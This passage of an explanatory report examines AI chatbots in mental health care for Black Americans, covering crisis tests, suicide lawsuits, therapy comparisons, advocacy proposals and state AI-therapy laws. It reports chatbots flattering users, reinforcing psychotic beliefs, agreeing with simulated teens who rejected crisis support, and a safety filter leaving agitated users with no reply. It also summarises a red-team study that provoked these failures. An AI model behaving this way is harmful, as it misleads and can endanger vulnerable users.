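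The researchers sorted the conversations by the user's age, intent and other features, but not by race or dialect, so the test can't show whether models miss more crises among Black users. Safety filters could cause such a gap. One model's filter produced no reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. If such a filter classified anger about racism as agitation, a Black user in crisis could get no reply.

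Earlier tests found a larger gap in referrals. In an October 2025 experiment with simulated teenagers, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer users to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Scienceline (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots in which the 24 intended for mental health also responded inadequately when users expressed suicidal thoughts.

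Newer models are probably better at identifying suicide risk. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that research by the AI testing organisation Transluce found chatbots improving at this. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers in these role plays but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. That could matter for people who express depression indirectly.

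Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that companies have not extended their improved suicide protections to most other conditions, including eating disorders, bipolar disorder and substance use.

### A death and the lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her parents, best friend or therapist before she died by suicide, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving 2024 she was using the word depression.

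The case doesn't show that the chatbot caused her death, or that she would have told someone else if ChatGPT had not existed. But she already had a therapist, so access to care was not enough to protect her. The privacy that attracts many users to chatbots can also hide a crisis from people who could intervene. Most of the young users in RAND's November survey had told nobody that they asked AI for mental health advice.

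By August 2026, OpenAI, Google and other companies faced multiple lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, and Florida had filed its own suit against OpenAI, Axios reported. In a filing in the case over teenager Adam Raine's death, OpenAI called the death "tragic" but denied responsibility. The lawsuits may establish what companies owe their users, but they don't measure how often chatbots do harm, because people don't sue over conversations that went well or crises that passed.

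### Flattery and users' ratings

Most users in the KFF and RAND surveys rated AI's mental health advice favourably. These ratings are weak evidence that the advice improved anyone's mental health, because chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Training chatbots on people's ratings may encourage this, since people often rate answers higher when the answers agree with them.

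Agreement can feel helpful while making a problem worse. Suppose a man with social anxiety asks whether he should skip a friend's party. A chatbot that tells him he is right to protect his peace will probably make him feel better that evening. A therapist using cognitive behavioural therapy would more likely encourage him to go for half an hour, because avoiding parties maintains the fear, but he might rate the chatbot higher.

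For Black users, it is important to distinguish being believed from being flattered. Many of the Black adults in Popowski's study feared that listeners would dismiss their experiences of racism. If a woman says that her manager made a racist remark, a good reply takes this seriously. A flattering reply would too, but it might also endorse her plan to resign that night without savings or another job, and she could still give both replies the highest rating for understanding.

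In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers tried to provoke failures in 20 longer chats, of about 40 exchanges each, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The testers recorded sycophantic replies in 15 of the chats and reinforcement of psychotic beliefs in 10. Ordinary users don't set out to make a chatbot fail, so these rates don't show how often these failures occur in everyday use. Voss describes a September 2026 test by the company Vals AI in which chatbots sometimes agreed with simulated teenagers who rejected crisis support.

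In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers and identified 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the researchers concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects users.

Even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could get credit for improvement it didn't cause. The people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without using it. If they had spent that time talking to a useless chatbot, many would probably have said it helped.

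### Compared with a therapist, or with nothing

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends on what the user would otherwise have. Suppose a good therapist would have lowered the PHQ-9 scores of Therabot's participants by 10 points. Therabot's 7.9-point reduction would then be about 2 points smaller than therapy's, but almost 4 points larger than the reduction from waiting. Therabot would therefore help someone with no prospect of seeing a good therapist, but someone who already sees one would do worse by switching.

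Much of the disagreement about chatbots comes from using different comparisons, so both sides can be right. The researchers who tested commercial therapy chatbots asked whether AI could safely replace mental health providers, and concluded that it could not. Jacobson starts from the shortage of providers. By his count, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

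Most Black adults with a mental illness received no treatment in the past year, so for them the relevant comparison is often between a chatbot and no care. The evidence on that comparison favours chatbots for depression, at least over a few weeks. But studies that use a waiting list to stand in for no care may overstate the benefit, because people on the list expect help and may put off looking for it elsewhere. People without a clinician may also have a pastor, a relative or a support group, and using a chatbot could reduce the time they spend with them.

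A Black patient's realistic alternative to a chatbot may also be a therapist who misreads their symptoms or dismisses their experience of racism. Neither the Therabot trial nor Kuta's compared a chatbot with any therapist. A trial could make this comparison by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, the first therapist available under their insurance, or a therapist of their choice.

For people in serious danger, the benefits of chatbots may not outweigh the risks. Immediate help could benefit them the most, but a bad reply could also do them the most harm, and without a clinician, nobody may notice that they are getting worse. A small average benefit for people with depression is not enough reason to leave a suicidal person with only a chatbot.

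### Whether chatbots replace care or lead to it

Among AI users who had ever seen a professional, Ueda and colleagues found that more had cut back on visits than had increased them. This net shift was no larger among Black respondents than among White respondents.

The shift was larger among people who had nobody to confide in. Of 66 such respondents, 24 went to therapy less often and 3 more often. Among the 120 who had suicidal thoughts, 36 went less often and 19 more often. These groups are small, and people may stop therapy because they have recovered, run out of money or lost their insurance. Still, losing contact with a professional could be most dangerous for isolated people.

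KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for mental health did not see a professional afterwards. The finding doesn't show how many would have seen one without AI, so it can't establish whether using AI made them more or less likely to do so.

A referral also helps only if the person follows it up. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of the non-profit Crisis Text Line has pointed out that it is uncertain who does. Tests like DistressBench end with the chatbot's reply. Researchers could go further by randomly giving some untreated people access to a chatbot and counting how many in each group had started treatment six months later. If they recruited enough Black participants, they could also see whether a chatbot narrows the treatment gap or makes going without treatment more bearable.

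## Proposals from Black organisations, tailored chatbots and laws on AI therapy

Black organisations, chatbot makers and state lawmakers have all responded to the use of AI for mental health, but little of what they propose would provide a therapist to a Black adult who can't find or afford one. The organisations mostly want better internet access, education and checks for bias. Black users may feel better understood by chatbots made for them, but there seems to be no published evidence that these work better than ordinary ones. The laws limit what companies can offer as therapy and mostly don't restrict ChatGPT.

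### What the NAACP recommends

In November 2026 the NAACP, the largest US civil rights organisation, and the drug company Sanofi released a report on AI and the health of Black Americans. According to San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026), the report warns that AI could widen health disparities where people lack clinics, internet access and tools they trust. It recommends expanding broadband, teaching people to use AI, strengthening community health education and campaigning for fairer technology policies.

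The report covers health care in general, and some of its figures are weak evidence about mental health. For example, it says 19% of people who use AI for health information turned to it because they couldn't afford a provider. KFF's March poll has the same figure, which covers users of all races and both physical and mental health. The report also found that all 154,000 Black residents of the Mississippi Delta live more than 25 miles from a hospital with a four- or five-star rating. Distance from a hospital matters a great deal for surgery, but most people with depression need an outpatient therapist.

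About 3.8 million Black Americans, roughly 8%, live in homes without a broadband subscription. Texting with a chatbot needs only a phone and a little mobile data, so broadband would help more with video appointments. With a good connection, a woman in the Mississippi Delta could see a Black therapist in Jackson without driving there, though she would still have to pay.

Nearly two-thirds of Black adults think racial bias is a major problem in health care, but only one-third expect AI to make it worse. This fits Pew's finding that Black adults are not unusually hostile to chatbots. Greater trust would benefit them only if the chatbots were trustworthy. Lessons in using AI could help more if they taught people when not to trust a chatbot, such as when it agrees with everything they write.

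The report draws partly on a survey of nearly 23,000 people. The NAACP (2026) calls the survey a "grassroots" assessment, so respondents probably volunteered and may not be representative, despite the large sample. Sanofi describes itself as "AI-powered" and has a commercial interest in public acceptance of health AI, although the report does little to promote it.

The NAACP's *Building a Healthier Future* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, is more specific. It calls for regular audits of AI tools that support diagnosis or other decisions in Medicare and Medicaid, with separate results for different groups of patients. Developers would have to disclose which groups are missing from their data. Such an audit might have detected the bias in the software that Parker and colleagues described.

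But audits of Medicaid tools would not cover the use of ChatGPT at home. The document devotes one paragraph to chatbots outside clinics, recommending that federal agencies support guidance on responsible design and "guardrails that prevent harm". It sets no standard for chatbots to meet and does not mention mental health.

Its proposed national system for reporting AI errors could be more useful to chatbot users, provided it accepted complaints about general-purpose chatbots. Thousands of reports in one place could reveal a pattern of bias that no single user would notice.

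### Advice for people who already use AI

The Black Emotional and Mental Health Collective (BEAM), a national organisation that provides training and grants, does not endorse AI. *AI is not care. It is a tool* (Barclay, 2026) sets out BEAM's advice for people who use AI anyway. AI can suggest journaling prompts and coping ideas or help someone organise their thoughts. It can't intervene in a crisis, and it may reinforce delusions because it reflects back what users tell it. BEAM recommends combining AI with real conversations and professional care, and pausing at any sign of emotional dependency.

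Advice to seek "professional care" is little use to someone who can't get it, but BEAM's website also links to peer support groups and a directory of Black practitioners who work online. It suggests that users ask themselves, "Who else knows what I am carrying?" This question may be the most practical part of the guidance, because it is free and doesn't require a therapist. Someone who realises they have told only ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts could tell a cousin or call 988 that evening.

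BEAM also objects to AI's use of electricity and water, which it says harms Black and low-income communities first. That is a reason to oppose new data centres, but it is not evidence about whether a chatbot helps the person using it.

Some Black practitioners are more hopeful, though mainly about uses other than therapy by chatbot. Nijima Smalls, the wellness coach, told McQueen that people have to find providers who take their insurance and then interview them for cultural fit, and that many give up. She thinks AI could match patients with suitable providers more efficiently. That would help insured patients who are tired of searching, but it wouldn't create any appointments, so patients would still face waiting lists where all the Black therapists are fully booked.

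Evon Inyang, a family therapist, suggested using AI to screen for depression and anxiety in new parents who have no therapist or don't feel safe speaking up. Earlier detection could be valuable, but parents who screen positive would still need treatment. Developers would also need to test any screening tool on Black parents first, because Rai and colleagues got poor results with Black people's Facebook posts.

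Jessica Gaddy, another therapist, wants Black researchers and clinicians to develop apps centred on spirituality, community and language. Smalls agrees that such tools have to be "for us by us", which fits what participants in Popowski's study wanted.

### Chatbots made for Black users

"Black Female Therapist" is a chatbot that the US company Youper made to run inside ChatGPT. Youper promised therapy for "the specific needs of Black individuals", according to Refinery29's *I Spoke To Chat GPT's "Black Female Therapist"*.

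Customised versions of ChatGPT generally consist of OpenAI's model with added instructions that apply in every conversation. The maker might tell the model to speak warmly, ask about racism at work and suggest breathing exercises, and can also attach reference documents. Unlike Therabot's developers, the maker does not train the model on therapy dialogues.

Instructions can easily change a chatbot's tone and the subjects it brings up, but they remove bias less reliably, as Gabriel and colleagues' mixed results with different models suggest. A tailored chatbot might therefore talk sensitively about racism and still give worse advice to someone who writes in African American English.

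A Black British woman writing for Refinery29 used the chatbot Black Female Therapist for three days. She told it she was tired of appearing strong. It called her exhaustion "deeply valid", connected it to "systemic barriers" and helped her write a daily mantra. She found the conversation more human than she had expected, but also felt that the chatbot was mimicking a Black woman. It validated her feelings in every reply, which could be good listening or flattery.

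An ordinary chatbot can do some of the same things. In *I tried a free AI chatbot for therapy*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Inquirer, Harvard student Gianna Tout-Puissant described using a free general-purpose chatbot because Black Female Therapist then required a paid subscription. She wrote that a White classmate had touched her braids and asked whether the hair was real. The chatbot identified this as a racial microaggression, although she hadn't said how she felt about it. It also suggested looking for a Black therapist.

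An earlier reply was clumsier. When she mentioned code-switching, or changing how she speaks and behaves to fit in at a mostly White university, the chatbot told her not to be too hard on herself if she slipped up. It also attributed her classmates' behaviour to their insecurities, which it had no way to verify.

Tout-Puissant's messages made it clear that she was Black and that the problem was race. A tailored chatbot could have an advantage with users who don't want to explain this first, just as many Black patients don't want to explain it to a new therapist. Two people's experiences aren't enough to show whether it has that advantage.

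Neither article mentions a trial of Black Female Therapist. Youper claims that people's symptoms improve in as little as two weeks with its separate app, but many people improve without any chatbot. A proper trial would give Black adults with depression the same model with or without the cultural instructions. If the instructions added a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, half the average effect of therapy chatbots on depression, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

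Keeley Taverner, a British-Jamaican psychotherapist, doubts that any chatbot can do this job. She asked who designs these systems and where the designers trained. She told Refinery29 that even Black designers have a limited view, since many Black Americans know little about the Windrush generation, the Caribbean migrants who came to Britain after the Second World War. She also expects AI to neglect spirituality, which is central to the way many of her clients cope.

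Youper's founder, the psychiatrist Jose Hamilton, said the company's "diverse team" of engineers, clinicians and cultural experts works to reduce bias. He did not say in the article whether Black clinicians had written the chatbot's instructions or checked its replies. Unless they did, the name implies a Black woman's experience and a therapist's training that the chatbot does not have. A developer could drop the character and keep the useful part, such as exercises written by Black therapists for coping with racism.

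Taverner's alternative is also out of reach for many people. She acknowledged that the Black clients at her private practice are generally middle class. She thinks AI may help some people as a "starting gate" into therapy.

### What Illinois prohibits

Calling a chatbot a therapist may now be illegal in some states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars people and companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The state can fine providers up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done, but users face no penalty.

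The Act exempts religious counselling and peer support, so pastors and support groups can continue their work. A chatbot can't qualify as peer support, because the Act defines it as help from people with lived experience of mental illness or of recovery from substance use. Self-help materials are also exempt if they don't "purport to offer therapy".

Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, though they need a client's written consent before using it with recorded or transcribed sessions. This could improve access a little, since a therapist who saved three hours of paperwork a week might see three more clients. However, therapists can't let AI communicate with clients therapeutically, even under supervision. A clinic with a long waiting list therefore can't offer patients a therapy chatbot and have staff check the conversations, as researchers did in the Therabot trial.

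### Laws in other states

*State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy as of 25 October. Moen's company makes an app, but the list is based on the official texts. In June 2026, Vermont passed a law similar to Illinois's. The table shows the other five states.

| State | In force since | Main rule | Maximum penalty per violation |
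|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or program it specifically to provide professional mental health care | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Much the same as Illinois | No dollar amount |
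| Tennessee | July 2026 | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

In November, Ruder (2026) counted seven states in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adding Colorado and Maine and leaving out Utah. Tennessee's law restricts only how companies describe their AI, so "ban" is too strong. Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. There is no federal law on the subject.

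A bill by California State Senator Steve Padilla would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through companion chatbots, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* explains. It passed almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

The governor had already signed a narrower law on companion chatbots that interact with minors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the law requires independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue.

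### Whether these laws cover ChatGPT

The laws on AI therapy probably don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless its maker offers it as therapy. Nevada bans AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, which describes a therapy app better than ChatGPT. Instructions that tell ChatGPT to act as a therapist might count as such programming, and a name like "Black Female Therapist" could break Nevada's rule against presenting AI as a therapist. So could "Psychologist", the name of a chatbot character that responded to anxiety and sadness with reassurance, according to CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026).

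Illinois's law is less clear about chatbots such as ChatGPT, which arguably provides a service that improves someone's mental health if it helps them through a panic attack. The law firm Taft reads the Act broadly in *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions*, arguing that it significantly restricts the use of AI for therapy and companionship, which the firm calls the top use of generative AI.

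That probably overstates the effect on general-purpose chatbots. The Act prohibits offering therapy and doesn't mention companionship. It counts emotional support and reassurance as therapeutic communication only in a "clinical or professional setting", and it uses that category only to limit what therapists may hand over to AI. Still, a regulator or court could read the definition of therapy more broadly.

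Another group of laws could cover more of the chatbots people use. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes rules for chatbots that hold ongoing conversations with users. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those of nine other states take effect in 2027. They generally require companies to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a plan for responding to users in crisis. Coverage varies by state, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall under one state's law but not another's.

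A crisis plan matters most to users who have no clinician. But a rule that only requires a referral may not change much, because most of the failures Rein and colleagues found were in other safety steps.

State rules may soon change, since legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Protection or a lost option

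There is a good case for restricting AI therapy, since some commercial therapy chatbots have done badly in tests. People may reasonably assume that something called a therapist has training and answers to a licensing board, and people with no clinician to correct bad advice most need that to be true. Black Americans have already had unequal care from human clinicians, and untested software could become the cheap form of care that poorer patients get.

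Opponents can reply that many of these people would otherwise get no care. Illinois's Act doesn't fund therapists. It also has no exception for chatbots that have done well in trials, so a company couldn't offer even Therabot as therapy there unless a licensed professional conducted it.

An uninsured woman in Chicago who wants help with depression can still talk to ChatGPT, but a company with a tested therapy chatbot has to stay out of Illinois or call its product self-help and hope that the exemption applies. The law may therefore push her towards the chatbot with less evidence behind it. However, if the only therapy apps on offer were bad, she would be better off without them.

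Utah's approach suits her better in some ways. She could use a mental health chatbot, and the company could not sell what she typed or use it to target ads. That addresses some of the privacy concerns Black adults raised in Parker's workshops. But disclosing that a chatbot is AI doesn't show whether it works.

The Illinois Act does not mention racial bias, and Moen lists no requirement to test for it in the other four states in the table. Legislators could borrow from the NAACP's proposals for Medicaid and let a company offer a chatbot as therapy if it had helped patients in an independent trial and the company had published the results by race. Trials large enough to report results by race would be expensive, and small companies, including Black-owned ones, might need public money to run them.
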